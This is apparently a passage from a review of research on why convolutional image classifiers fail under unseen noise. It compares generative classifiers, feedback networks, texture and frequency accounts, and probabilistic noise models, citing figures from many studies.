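Before diffusion classifiers, the main candidates for photographs were normalizing flows. A flow is a neural network f that can run backwards without losing information, so every image x has exactly one code f(x), with as many numbers as the image has. If the codes of each class follow their own Gaussian distribution, the likelihood of an image is exact:

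log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, 1) + log |det J(x)|

Here μ_y is the centre of class y, and the last term measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. A flow needs no search and no encoder that might estimate the latent variables badly, so it avoids two weaknesses of variational autoencoders.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained flows on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With plain likelihood training, accuracy was 96.9% on the digits but only 56.8% on the photographs, because the label has very little effect on the likelihood a model assigns to an image. Knowing which of ten classes a picture belongs to shortens its description by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while their model needed more than 10,000 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 picture. A model can therefore ignore the label and lose less than 0.1% of its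 score. Giving the label more weight in training raised accuracy on the photographs to 84.0%.

Because the label contributes so little to the log-likelihood, such a classifier could also be sensitive to noise. A lead of about 14 nats is enough for 99.999% confidence in one of ten classes, whereas the log-likelihood of the whole picture is in the thousands. Noise that shifts this total by slightly different amounts under different labels can easily reverse their order. Fetaya and colleagues didn't test random noise, so this remains a prediction.

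Fetaya and colleagues tested blends of two images from different classes. On MNIST, halfway blends were much less likely under the flow model than real digits. On CIFAR-10, blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs, and the model's outlier test accepted all of them. To find the cause, they put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still recognised 98% of the digits, but it now made the same mistake with blends as it had on CIFAR-10. A complex background was enough to cause the failure, so any result on MNIST may not hold for photographs.

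Zimmermann and colleagues' model correctly rated blended photographs as less likely than real ones, but it still misclassified all 216 test images after tiny changes designed to fool it.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled flows up to ImageNet. They matched the design to a ResNet-50 as closely as they could, at about twice the computing cost, and trained it with a two-part loss:

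L = L_X + β L_Y

L_X rewards a good model of the images, and L_Y rewards separating the classes. Accuracy was 67.3% with β = 1. It rose steadily with β and reached 76.3% when only L_Y was used, just below the ResNet-50's 77.4%. Over the same range, the number of bits needed to describe each pixel value grew from 4.3 to 47, so the most accurate version modelled the images very poorly.

Mackowiak and colleagues found that their flows flagged unusual inputs better than the ResNet-50 did and were less often wrong when very confident. But they report that two advantages found in earlier work, better generalisation to shifted data and immunity to attacks, do not hold on ImageNet.

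### Wrong labels in the training data

Noise in the training data is a different problem from noise in a test image. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) corrupted the training labels rather than the pixels, and found class-conditional diffusion models much more fragile than discriminative classifiers. In the most extreme condition, they added one randomly mislabelled example for every correct one, so half of the labels were wrong.

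| Measure | Correct labels only | Half of the labels wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: generated pictures that match the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10: classifier's accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100: generated pictures that match the requested class | 65.2% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100: classifier's accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |

The two kinds of score measure different abilities. Peng and Jin had each diffusion model generate pictures and used a separate classifier to check what the pictures showed. If half of the training pictures labelled "cat" are not cats, a perfect model of that data will also draw something else half of the time. That would give a score of about 47% on CIFAR-10, so accurate learning from bad labels would explain most of the fall to 40.6%.

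The same model might still classify well. Half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats, compared with only about 6% of those under each of the other nine labels. A cat picture is therefore still most likely under the label "cat", and a classifier using Bayes' rule would pick the right class. Peng and Jin did not use their diffusion models as classifiers, so it is unknown how much wrong labels would harm a diffusion classifier. Not all generative models are this fragile. When Peng and Jin replaced half of the words in a language model's training text with random ones, its error on clean text rose only modestly.

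## Does adding feedback to a convolutional network make it robust?

One way to use a generative model with less computation is to keep a convolutional network and add connections that run backwards, from later layers to earlier ones. The network then processes each image several times, and its first classification can change how the earlier layers respond. These networks have often classified noisy images more accurately than ordinary convolutional networks. But most of them also did more computation per image, and some had trained on the test noise, so feedback may not be the reason they did better.

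### Early recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back into itself over several time steps. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared lateral connections, which return a layer's output to the same layer, with top-down connections, which send it to the layer below. With both, the input to layer m at time t is

z(t, m) = W_b h(t, m−1) + W_l h(t−1, m) + W_t h(t−1, m+1) + b

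Here h is a layer's output, and W_b, W_l and W_t are the bottom-up, lateral and top-down filters. Without the lateral and top-down terms, this is an ordinary convolutional layer.

All the networks had two hidden layers, and the recurrent ones ran for four time steps. Because recurrent connections add parameters, Spoerer and colleagues also enlarged the feedforward network, either by doubling the number of filters or by widening them from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 pixels. The table gives error rates on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise. The noise level is in units of each pixel's standard deviation.

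| Network | Parameters | No noise | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | 9,898 | 3.0% | 13.0% | 39.0% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 38,218 | 2.4% | 10.6% | 35.2% |
| Feedforward, wider filters | 26,794 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| Top-down connections | 19,114 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Lateral connections | 28,330 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Both | 37,546 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 8.9% |

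Under strong noise, the top-down network made half as many errors as the best feedforward network, with fewer parameters. Spoerer and colleagues had expected no benefit under noise, because a linear filter that is best for detecting an edge remains best when independent noise is added. Widening the plain feedforward network's filters alone closed 21.6 of the 30.3 points between it and the top-down network. Recurrence also widens the area of the image that affects each unit, which may explain part of its benefit.

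The experiment doesn't test unseen noise, because the networks were trained on the same kind of noisy digits they were tested on. It also doesn't control for depth, because information can pass through a hidden layer eight times before the top-down network produces its answer, compared with twice in the feedforward networks.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain why depth matters so much. "Unrolling" a recurrent network, by laying out its time steps one after another, produces a deeper feedforward network that computes the same function, with the same filters repeated at several depths. A fair control therefore needs about as many successive computations as the recurrent network and a similar number of parameters. They also describe a later recurrent network that stopped computing once it was confident enough. It was about as accurate as each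 of three feedforward networks when its average computation matched theirs.

### Feedback that regenerates features

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, made the backward path an explicit generative model. Their network, CNN-F, uses a model closely related to the one from which Patel and colleagues derived an ordinary convolutional network. It looks for a label, a set of latent variables and a set of image features that agree, meaning that each is the most probable given the other two. The loop works like this:

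1. The early convolutional layers turn the image into features h.
2. The remaining layers estimate the label and the latent variables z, which record which units were on and which position won each max-pooling step.
3. The backward path starts from the label scores and generates the features expected at each layer, g(ℓ−1) = Wᵀ(ℓ) [z(ℓ) · g(ℓ)]. It uses the forward filters W in reverse, so it needs no separate filters of its own.
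4. The network moves its features a small step towards the generated ones, h ← h + η(g − h), makes a similar correction in the later layers, and returns to step 2.

From the second pass on, the feedback also changes the ReLUs. When the generated value is negative, a unit flips the sign of its input before applying the ReLU, so it can respond to an expected negative value instead of setting it to zero. Training rewards correct labels and penalises the squared difference between the original features and the generated ones.

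Huang and colleagues measured robustness with adversarial attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, CNN-F resisted attacks better than the same convolutional network without feedback when neither had been trained on attacked images. Training with more iterations increased the benefit. They then trained both kinds of network on attacked images from CIFAR-10. Under a standard gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by about 0.03, the ordinary network was 42.3% accurate and CNN-F 48.9%. But under an attack that estimates gradients by trial and error, the ordinary network was 66.6% accurate and CNN-F 51.5% when the attack targeted its whole loop. Averaging the answers from all of CNN-F's passes raised its accuracy to 58.8%.

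The controls had about as many parameters as CNN-F but were much shallower, since unrolling CNN-F multiplies its depth by the number of iterations. For CIFAR-10, CNN-F also learned from both clean and attacked images and had the extra reconstruction penalty, whereas standard adversarial training uses only attacked images. CNN-F's lead could therefore come from feedback, depth or the training objective.

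For additive noise and blur, Huang and colleagues show examples of images that the feedback restored but don't report accuracies. Networks that resist attacks often do poorly on ordinary corruptions, so CNN-F's scores against attacks are very weak evidence of how it handles unseen noise.

The correction is also small, so the feedback may contribute little to the network's robustness. The CIFAR-10 network used η = 0.1 and two iterations, which would move h only 19% of the way towards the generated features if those features stayed the same.

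### A reconstruction used as a mask

In *Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks*, Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2022) trained a feedback network on clean MNIST digits alone and tested it on all fifteen corruptions in MNIST-C, so the corruptions were definitely unseen. The network's convolutional encoder turns an image into ten "object capsules", one for each digit. Each capsule is a list of 16 numbers that describe the digit's appearance, and its length as a vector measures the support for that digit. A decoder can turn any capsule into an image.

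The network uses these drawings to decide which pixels to keep:

1. It encodes the image and finds the digit with the most support.
2. It draws that digit from its capsule.
3. It keeps the pixels where the drawing is brighter than 0.1, removes the rest of the image, and rescales the brightness of what remains.
4. It classifies the masked image. The loop ends when the entropy of the label probabilities falls below 0.6, or after five passes.

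A smaller loop controls how strongly each feature i contributes to each digit j. The connection's original weight is multiplied by

c_ij = a_ij r_ij

Here a_ij measures how well the feature agrees with the capsule, and r_ij is higher when digit j's drawing is closer to the image. Both lie between 0.5 and 1, so a poor match can weaken a connection to a quarter of its strength but can't remove it. After three rounds, digits that reproduce the image badly get less support. The effect resembles explaining away, but RCN's messages also depend on which features already explain a given pixel.

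Ahn and colleagues also reported average accuracy on eight corruptions that mostly preserve the digit's overall shape: the two noises, the two blurs, fog, spatter, the dotted line and the zigzag. The last two rows of the table come from experiments by Mu and Gilmer and by Rusak and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues took the 82.5% for ABS from Mu and Gilmer. That average includes clean digits as a sixteenth condition; on the corruptions alone, ABS averaged 81.4%.

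| Network | All fifteen corruptions | Eight shape-preserving corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback, ResNet-18 encoder | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| With feedback, two-layer encoder | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 81.9% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| Original capsule network | 75.1% | 81.9% |
| ABS | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network | 90.7% | 95.1% |
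| ResNet-free network trained on Gaussian noise | 92.4% | about 97% |

The feedback network with a ResNet-18 encoder did best of the networks Ahn and colleagues compared, including three adversarially trained ones. But they left out Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network, which is stronger than the ordinary networks Ahn and colleagues trained. The feedback network beats Mu and Gilmer's by only about 1 point on each average, and its accuracy varied by about 0.7 points between training runs. Rusak and colleagues' network beat the feedback network on both averages with a single forward pass, though it had the advantage of being trained on Gaussian noise.

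Feedback helped most on fog. The network averaged 1.4 passes per image, but more than two on foggy ones. Fog brightens the background and lowers contrast. The mask removes the background, and the rescaling restores contrast. A simpler way to clean up the image might therefore work about as well, but Ahn and colleagues didn't test one.

They removed each part of the feedback in turn. Without the mask, the ResNet-18 version's accuracy fell by more than 6 points. Without the loop that adjusts the connections, its accuracy stayed the same, but it needed more passes. That loop improved accuracy only in the version with the two-layer encoder.

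The mask thus accounts for more than 6 of the roughly 10 points between the feedback network and the ordinary ResNet-18. The rest may come from the capsules or from learning to reconstruct digits, which can act as regularisation by discouraging a network from overfitting its training data. Ahn and colleagues found that the ordinary network overfitted when they replaced its two-layer encoder with a ResNet-18, while the feedback network improved. With the two-layer encoder, feedback gave no advantage on the full set of fifteen corruptions and a 1-point advantage on the eight.

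The drawings don't need much detail. A network trained to produce blurred drawings was 91.8% accurate, compared with 92.1% for one trained to produce full ones. A wrong drawing can also mislead the network. When a zigzag crossed a 1, the network drew a 7 that included part of the line, and when specks joined the two upright strokes of a 4, it drew a 9.

In *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2024) compared a later version of the network with people. The digits that took people longest to recognize also needed more passes through the network, and people and the network confused similar pairs of digits. They also report better accuracy than a feedforward network on ImageNet-C, but describe that test as limited.

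### Feedback with and without dropout

Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, used much more closely matched controls. Every network had three convolutional layers with lateral connections and ran for ten time steps. Half of the networks also had top-down connections from the last layer to the first. The other half had wider layers to compensate, which gave them 1.57 million parameters, compared with 1.59 million in the networks with top-down connections. They trained ten networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 photographs without added distortions.

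They also trained each design with and without dropout, which silences units at random during training (here with probability 0.5). Dropout is a simpler form of internal noise than the one Preble and colleagues matched to a particular corruption.

The test images had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 on 5% to 95% of their pixels. Without dropout, the networks with top-down feedback were less accurate than those without it as the noise increased. With dropout, the order reversed, and the networks with feedback were the most accurate of all. Feedback by itself therefore didn't produce robustness to this unseen noise, even though it added computation and made the longest path from image to answer about two and a half times as long.

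Greco and colleagues drew new noise at every time step, which made combining information over time unusually useful. Ignoring the effect of clipping, averaging ten such images would make the noise about three times weaker. This isn't possible with a single noisy photograph, so the ranking might change if the noise stayed fixed. All the networks had lateral connections and could combine time steps to some extent, but feedback may have improved this ability.

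Greco and colleagues suggest that feedback and dropout together work by confining the first layer's activity to fewer independent dimensions. Their measurements support this only in part, because feedback reduced the number of dimensions on noisy images even without dropout, yet networks with feedback alone were less accurate than networks with neither.

On ImageNet, *Deep Feedback Models* (2025) reports that feedback raised accuracy from 36.3% to 41.8% without noise and from 26.0% to 27.8% at the highest noise level. The paper interprets this as greater robustness because the feedback model was more accurate at every noise level. But between no noise and the highest level, accuracy fell by 14.0 points with feedback and 10.3 points without it, so the feedback model's lead came mostly from classifying clean images better.

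### Occluded objects and deeper feedforward networks

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deeper feedforward network can replace recurrence. They placed one item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST in front of another, hiding 50% to 75% of the item behind, and trained 23 network designs to name both items. The networks trained on occluded images, so the experiment does not test whether they can cope with a difficulty absent from training.

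Recurrent networks were more accurate than feedforward networks with the same number of layers. Running a recurrent network for five steps instead of two also improved its accuracy without adding parameters. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent networks and nearly matched the best one, which ran for ten steps. Accuracy depended much more on computational depth than on the number of parameters, and it levelled off beyond a depth of about eight. Forcing some layers of the deep feedforward network to share filters, as the layers of an unrolled recurrent network do, made it slightly less accurate.

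Recurrent networks still had a practical advantage because they were much more accurate for a given number of parameters. Kang and colleagues found that almost all of them were modestly better at recognising the hidden item if they also had to identify the item in front one step earlier. Identifying the hidden item first didn't help them recognise the one in front, which was fully visible anyway.

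To check that the networks were using information about the front item, Kang and colleagues replaced a network's internal state after the first step with one from an image that had the same hidden item behind a different front item. Accuracy on the hidden item fell, while accuracy on the front item hardly changed. They call this use of information about the front item "explaining away", in a looser sense than in RCN.

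Even this benefit didn't require recurrence. Feedforward networks that identified the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one did better on the hidden item than networks that identified the two in the opposite order. Kang and colleagues had both kinds of network identify the hidden item at the same depth, so the order made the difference. People showed a similar effect, identifying 76.5% of hidden objects after a preview of the object in front and 72.5% after a preview of an unrelated one.

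### Reconstruction, repetition or regularisation?

An experiment with variational autoencoders separates the effect of reconstruction from that of repetition better than experiments with the hybrid networks do. In *Iterative VAE as a predictive brain model for out-of-distribution generalization*, Boutin, Zerroug and colleagues (2020) trained several generative models on clean MNIST digits. They then had each model reconstruct digits with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur, and gave the reconstructions to a convolutional classifier also trained only on clean digits.

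One of the models, an iterative VAE, starts from the encoder's estimate ψ of the latent variables and improves it for each image:

ψ ← ψ − η ∇_ψ L(x, ψ)

The loss L is the negative of the evidence lower bound.

Reconstructing the noisy digits just once made the classifier much more accurate on them. The iterative VAE started at about the same accuracy as the ordinary one, then improved greatly with further steps, especially under strong noise. Its weights didn't change between steps, so neither extra parameters nor regularisation during training can explain that improvement. Li and Han's comparison of searches and encoders supports the same conclusion.

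Robustness to noise also depends on which computation the model repeats. Each step in Boutin and colleagues' method compares the image with what a model of clean digits can produce. Giving more weight to the prior over latent variables improved accuracy under strong noise and reduced it under weak noise, as one would expect if the method's robustness came partly from knowledge of clean digits. In Greco and colleagues' networks, whose feedback had no reconstruction objective, the extra computation helped against noise only when the networks were also trained with dropout.

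The best-supported explanation is therefore that repeated computation helps with unseen noise when a model of clean images guides it. In this explanation, regularisation can add to the benefit or, for some kinds of feedback, be necessary for it. Almost all the evidence that guided computation helps comes from digits. A useful control for Ahn and colleagues' network would be a feedforward network with the same depth and number of parameters, trained to classify and reconstruct the same clean digits but with no feedback at test time.

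## What explains the gap?

There are at least six explanations for why convolutional networks lose more accuracy on unseen noise than some other models do. Most concern a difference between discriminative and generative models, but a good explanation should also account for two sets of results that don't follow that division. Deep belief networks (DBNs) and classifiers built from variational autoencoders fail on some unseen corruptions even though they are generative, and convolutional networks trained on Gaussian noise, which are discriminative, withstand several noises they never trained on.

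### Any feature that predicts the label

A discriminative network is trained to predict correct labels, regardless of which image features it uses. If a fragile feature predicts the label as well as the object's shape does, the network can learn to rely on that feature instead of shape. Its accuracy then falls when noise destroys the feature.

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added noise-like cues to the photographs in CIFAR-10. In one version, each class had its own density of black and white specks, between 3% and 6% of the pixels. In another, they changed one pixel out of 50,176, whose position and colour depended on the class. Two convolutional networks trained on these pictures classified test pictures with the same cues almost perfectly. Without the cues, their accuracy dropped to near chance. When a picture had the cue for a different class, the networks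 tended to choose that class.

Earlier training on unaltered pictures did not protect against the effect of the single-pixel cue. One network reached nearly 90% accuracy on unaltered pictures, but after further training on pictures with the cue, its accuracy on pictures without it fell close to chance. The cue still did harm when only 90% of the training pictures had it, with accuracy of about 70% on pictures without it.

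Malhotra and colleagues added these cues themselves, so their results show that networks will use noise-like features, but not whether ordinary photographs contain any. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary photographs do contain such features. They filtered ImageNet's photographs until only very fine detail remained. The filtered images look almost blank to a person, but networks trained on them were more than 50% accurate.

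A generative classifier can't score well in training by relying on one convenient cue, because it has to account for the whole input. Li and colleagues tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by measuring the training gradient, which determines how much each example changes the model. They used online comments in which a misleading cue usually gives the right answer. On the comments where it does, the discriminative model's gradient soon fell almost to zero, so it learned almost nothing more from them. The generative model's gradient rose slightly over training.

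They also added a generative objective, p(x), to a discriminative model, but its accuracy on the worst group of comments stayed at about 35%. A classifier that used p(x|y) for its decisions scored 61%. A DBN is similar to the first model, since it learns to model images but then labels them with a feedforward pass.

The advantage of generative classifiers depends on the data. Li and colleagues built an artificial problem with one reliable feature, one misleading feature that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. A simple generative classifier gave the misleading feature almost no weight after 16 examples, while a discriminative one needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse on ordinary and shifted data.

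This explanation is also consistent with the success of noise training, because noise in the training pictures makes fragile features less useful. It does not easily account for the failure of Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), the classifier built from ten variational autoencoders, on fog and stripes, because ABS is never trained discriminatively.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues proposed a frequency-based account of which features are fragile. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the broad patterns.

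To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they added one wave at a time:

x′ = x + r v U

Here U is a single wave pattern of size 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly 1 or −1. An ordinary network made many errors for every frequency except the lowest. Training on Gaussian noise made a network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. As expected from these changes, accuracy rose on noise and fell on fog. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, including those of a network trained and tested on images with high frequencies filtered out.

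| Corruption | Standard training | Training on Gaussian noise | High frequencies removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The last column suggests that frequency is only a small part of the explanation for noise. The filter keeps a 15-by-15 square of frequencies out of 32 by 32, so it removes about 78% of the energy of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. But it raised accuracy on the two noises by only 6 or 7 points, compared with 25 to 29 for Gaussian training. Networks trained on noise must therefore learn to do more than ignore fine detail. On glass blur, however, the filter did better than Gaussian training.

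Yin and colleagues themselves report a result that frequency alone doesn't explain. They trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If only frequency mattered, the training should have helped. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry most of their information at low frequencies.

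Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Training that changed these sensitivities improved accuracy on robustness tests.

### Texture, or a layer in front

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks might treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people perceive it as a layer in front of the picture. Human vision may have a mechanism that sorts surfaces by depth, and the researchers thought a similar mechanism might help networks handle unfamiliar distortions. If they are right, a network that relies less on texture should withstand noise better.

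*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) measured this reliance as shape bias, using pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People had a shape bias of 96%, while four convolutional networks had between 17% and 43%, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

They then repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also handled uniform noise and most other distortions better than the standard network, without training on any of them. On ImageNet-C, training on both ordinary and repainted pictures cut the errors on the three noises from 80–83% of AlexNet's to 66–68%. Training on repainted pictures alone cut them to 71–73%, but increased errors on some blurs so much that the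 overall score was slightly worse than the standard network's.

Repainting makes texture useless and also makes the training pictures more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects using a small ResNet and 20 ImageNet classes. They trained one network partly on edge maps, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture. On 400 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the ordinary network gave 63 shape answers, the best network trained on repainted pictures gave 156, and the best trained on edge maps gave 193.

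Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles in the training pictures, and that the preference for shape is a by-product. If reliance on shape made networks robust, the edge-map network should have done best on corrupted pictures, but repainting improved robustness more consistently than edge maps did. The most robust network trained on repainted edge maps blended with the original photographs, and the blending greatly reduced its preference for shape. The ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained on diffusion-style noise fits the same conclusion, since it preferred shape much more than a standard network but was hardly more accurate on distorted pictures.

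Networks may not rely on texture as much as the original test suggested. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test's pictures had texture covering the background as well as the object, and that the textures contained pieces of contour. People also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to rely on shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces, which breaks up small shapes, left it with 28%. After the same shuffling, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%.

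The smoothing removed only about half of the texture by Burgert and colleagues' measure, so the 80% probably understates how much the network relies on texture. Still, the 28% suggests that noise can also do harm by disrupting small shapes. Specks and grain break up short edges more than they hide an object's overall outline, so a network that depends on small shapes would lose accuracy even if it never confused noise with texture.

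The speck experiment by Malhotra and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether networks treat noise as part of the object. Their networks learned the density of the specks as a property of each class, so nothing in the architecture automatically separates noise from the object. However, density did predict the class in those pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on clean photographs mistakes new noise for a familiar texture.

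### Activations outside the trained range

Training determines a network's behaviour only for the internal activations that the training images produce. Noise can move these activations to values that later layers never received during training, and the layers' output for those values could be almost anything.

A single ReLU unit shows how this happens. Let a be its input on a clean picture, and suppose noise adds a random Gaussian amount with standard deviation s. The unit's average output is

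a Φ(a/s) + s φ(a/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. Without noise, inputs of −1 and +1 give outputs of 0 and 1. With s = 2, the average outputs are 0.40 and 1.40. They still differ by 1, so the unit still carries information about the object, but both are 0.40 too high. The outputs rise because the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the disturbance and keeps the positive half.

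Similar shifts in thousands of units would push the class scores in roughly the same direction for every noisy picture, whatever object it shows. This would explain why networks gave one label to almost everything under strong noise, and why that label differed between networks trained on the same photographs. If the noise looked like some object's texture, these networks should have given the same label more often.

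The best evidence comes from experiments that correct the activations without changing the filters. Re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics from corrupted pictures recovered a little under a third of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C. Mummadi and colleagues trained only the scale and offset in the normalisation layers on corrupted pictures, which improved robustness considerably. They conclude that ordinary networks already learn features that survive corruption but give them little weight.

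If this explanation is right, training on one noise should help with another when the two produce similar activations. Mintun and colleagues found such a relationship for most of the corruptions they tested. Yin and colleagues' results also fit the explanation. They trained networks on nearly all of CIFAR-10-C's corruptions and tested them on one they had left out. With shot and speckle noise in the training set, accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%. In the 2018 experiments on much stronger noise, training on the other distortions barely helped with salt-and-pepper noise, perhaps because none of them produced similar activations.

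Shifted activations can also explain some failures of generative models. A white border changes the input to a DBN's hidden units just as noise changes the input to a ReLU. The encoder of a variational autoencoder is an ordinary feedforward network, so noise can shift its activations too. But ABS drops its encoder at test time, and its decoders receive latent values much like those they trained on, so its failure on stripes needs another explanation.

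### Separating shape from surface

The recursive cortical network (RCN) describes an object's contours separately from its surface, and the object separately from its background. George and colleagues justify this partly on the grounds that images mostly consist of smooth regions separated by sharp boundaries. They also cite the visual cortex, which has separate columns for contours and surfaces, and children, who can recognise line drawings without training on them. If this separation makes RCN robust, changes in colour or texture should do little damage, and corruptions that add false contours should do more.

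Tests on handwritten digits are weak evidence on whether separating shape from surface helps, because digits have almost no surface detail. RCN's simpler relative, the hierarchical compositional network (HCN), has no surface model, yet it was 18.6 points more accurate than a convolutional network on digits with pixel noise, so the separation can't explain that lead. HCN did much worse on digits with grids and crossing lines than on digits with pixel noise, as one would expect of a model that detects strokes.

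Simpler built-in structure can also make a network less dependent on noise. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular width and angle. With wide enough stripes, the network no longer relied on the specks or the single pixel. But accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to 70%, partly because the pictures were greyscale and each network had filters of only one width. In the HCN comparison, both models received edge-filtered images and the convolutional network still did badly under noise, so edge filters alone are not enough.

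Convolutional networks that succeed after noise training have no separate surface model. The separation may help, but robustness doesn't require it.

### Noise as a cause of its own

A generative model scores a class by how well that class accounts for the image. If the model cannot attribute a pixel to noise, the class has to account for the noise too.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model has two classes, A and B, and expects every pixel to follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the value that the class predicts. Ten pixels have the value 0.4. Class A predicts 0.4 for them and class B predicts 0.6. Each pixel x changes the log-probability in favour of A by

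[(x − μ_B)² − (x − μ_A)²] / (2 × 0.1²)

where μ_A and μ_B are the predicted values. That is 0.04/0.02, or 2 nats per pixel, so the ten pixels favour A by 20 nats. Now noise turns one more pixel white, at a place where A predicts black (0) and B predicts white (1). That pixel alone favours B by 1/0.02, or 50 nats. B wins by 30 nats, even though ten pixels out of eleven support A.

The second model is the same except that each pixel has a 5% chance of being noise, with any value from 0 to 1 equally likely:

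p(x|μ) = 0.95 N(x; μ, 0.1²) + 0.05

| | Gaussian model | Model that allows for noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pixels at 0.4 | A ahead by 20 | A ahead by 19.2 |
| One white pixel | B ahead by 50 | B ahead by 4.3 |
| Total | B wins by 30 | A wins by 14.9 |

The ten clean pixels count for almost as much as before. The white pixel counts for far less, because it could now be noise under class A. No pixel can favour one class over the other by more than about 4.3 nats, however badly it fits, so it would take five such white pixels to put B ahead.

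Both models in this example are generative, but only the second allows for noise. Widening the first model's Gaussian wouldn't solve the problem. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ten pixels favour A by 0.8 nats and the white pixel favours B by 2, so B still wins. The ratio between the two is 2 to 5 at any standard deviation, so the outcome depends on the shape of the noise distribution rather than its overall level.

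ABS uses a fixed Gaussian for every pixel, like the first model, yet it withstands a lot of salt-and-pepper noise. The example's one speck falls where the wrong class predicts white, whereas the effects of scattered specks mostly cancel. MNIST-C's inverted stripe is more like the example, because its pixels can all count towards the same wrong class. A direct test would be to add the 5% noise term to ABS, change nothing else and rerun MNIST-C.

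Even the second model would fail on a stripe or a block. If ten specks form a white block where B predicts white, they favour B by 43 nats, because the model treats the specks as independent. Suppose the model also allows a 5% chance that a single white block covers ten neighbouring pixels, at any of 100 positions. Class A then needs only one unlikely event to explain the block, which lowers its log-probability by about 7.6 nats, and A is again the more probable class. RCN can similarly attribute missing pixels to an object in front, and Tang and colleagues' robust Boltzmann machine learns the shapes of the things that cover faces.

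HCN's results fit this account. Its settings for how often noise turns a pixel on or off limit how much any one pixel can affect the result. This should help with pixel noise but not with a grid, whose pixels are not independent. HCN did far better on pixel noise than on the grid. A DBN has no such settings, and it became far more accurate on random white pixels when a cleaning step released the units that seemed corrupted.

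A discriminative network can learn the same rule without an explicit variable for noise. If 5% of the pixels in its training images are random, the best possible estimate of p(y|x) gives a white speck the same limited weight as the second model does. Training on strong Gaussian noise may have a similar effect, since clipping makes it partly resemble salt-and-pepper noise.

The same reasoning suggests why training on uniform noise failed to help with salt-and-pepper noise in 2018. At 30% contrast, clean pixels lie between 0.35 and 0.65. Uniform noise with a width of 0.35 can turn a pixel pure white only if it was already at the top of that range, so a classifier suited to that noise should treat a white pixel as almost conclusive evidence of a bright object. The networks had also trained on stronger uniform noise, which can turn darker pixels white. But most pixels in a salt-and-pepper image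 are undisturbed, which could lead a network to treat the noise as weak uniform noise. Nobody has tested whether the networks learned such a rule.

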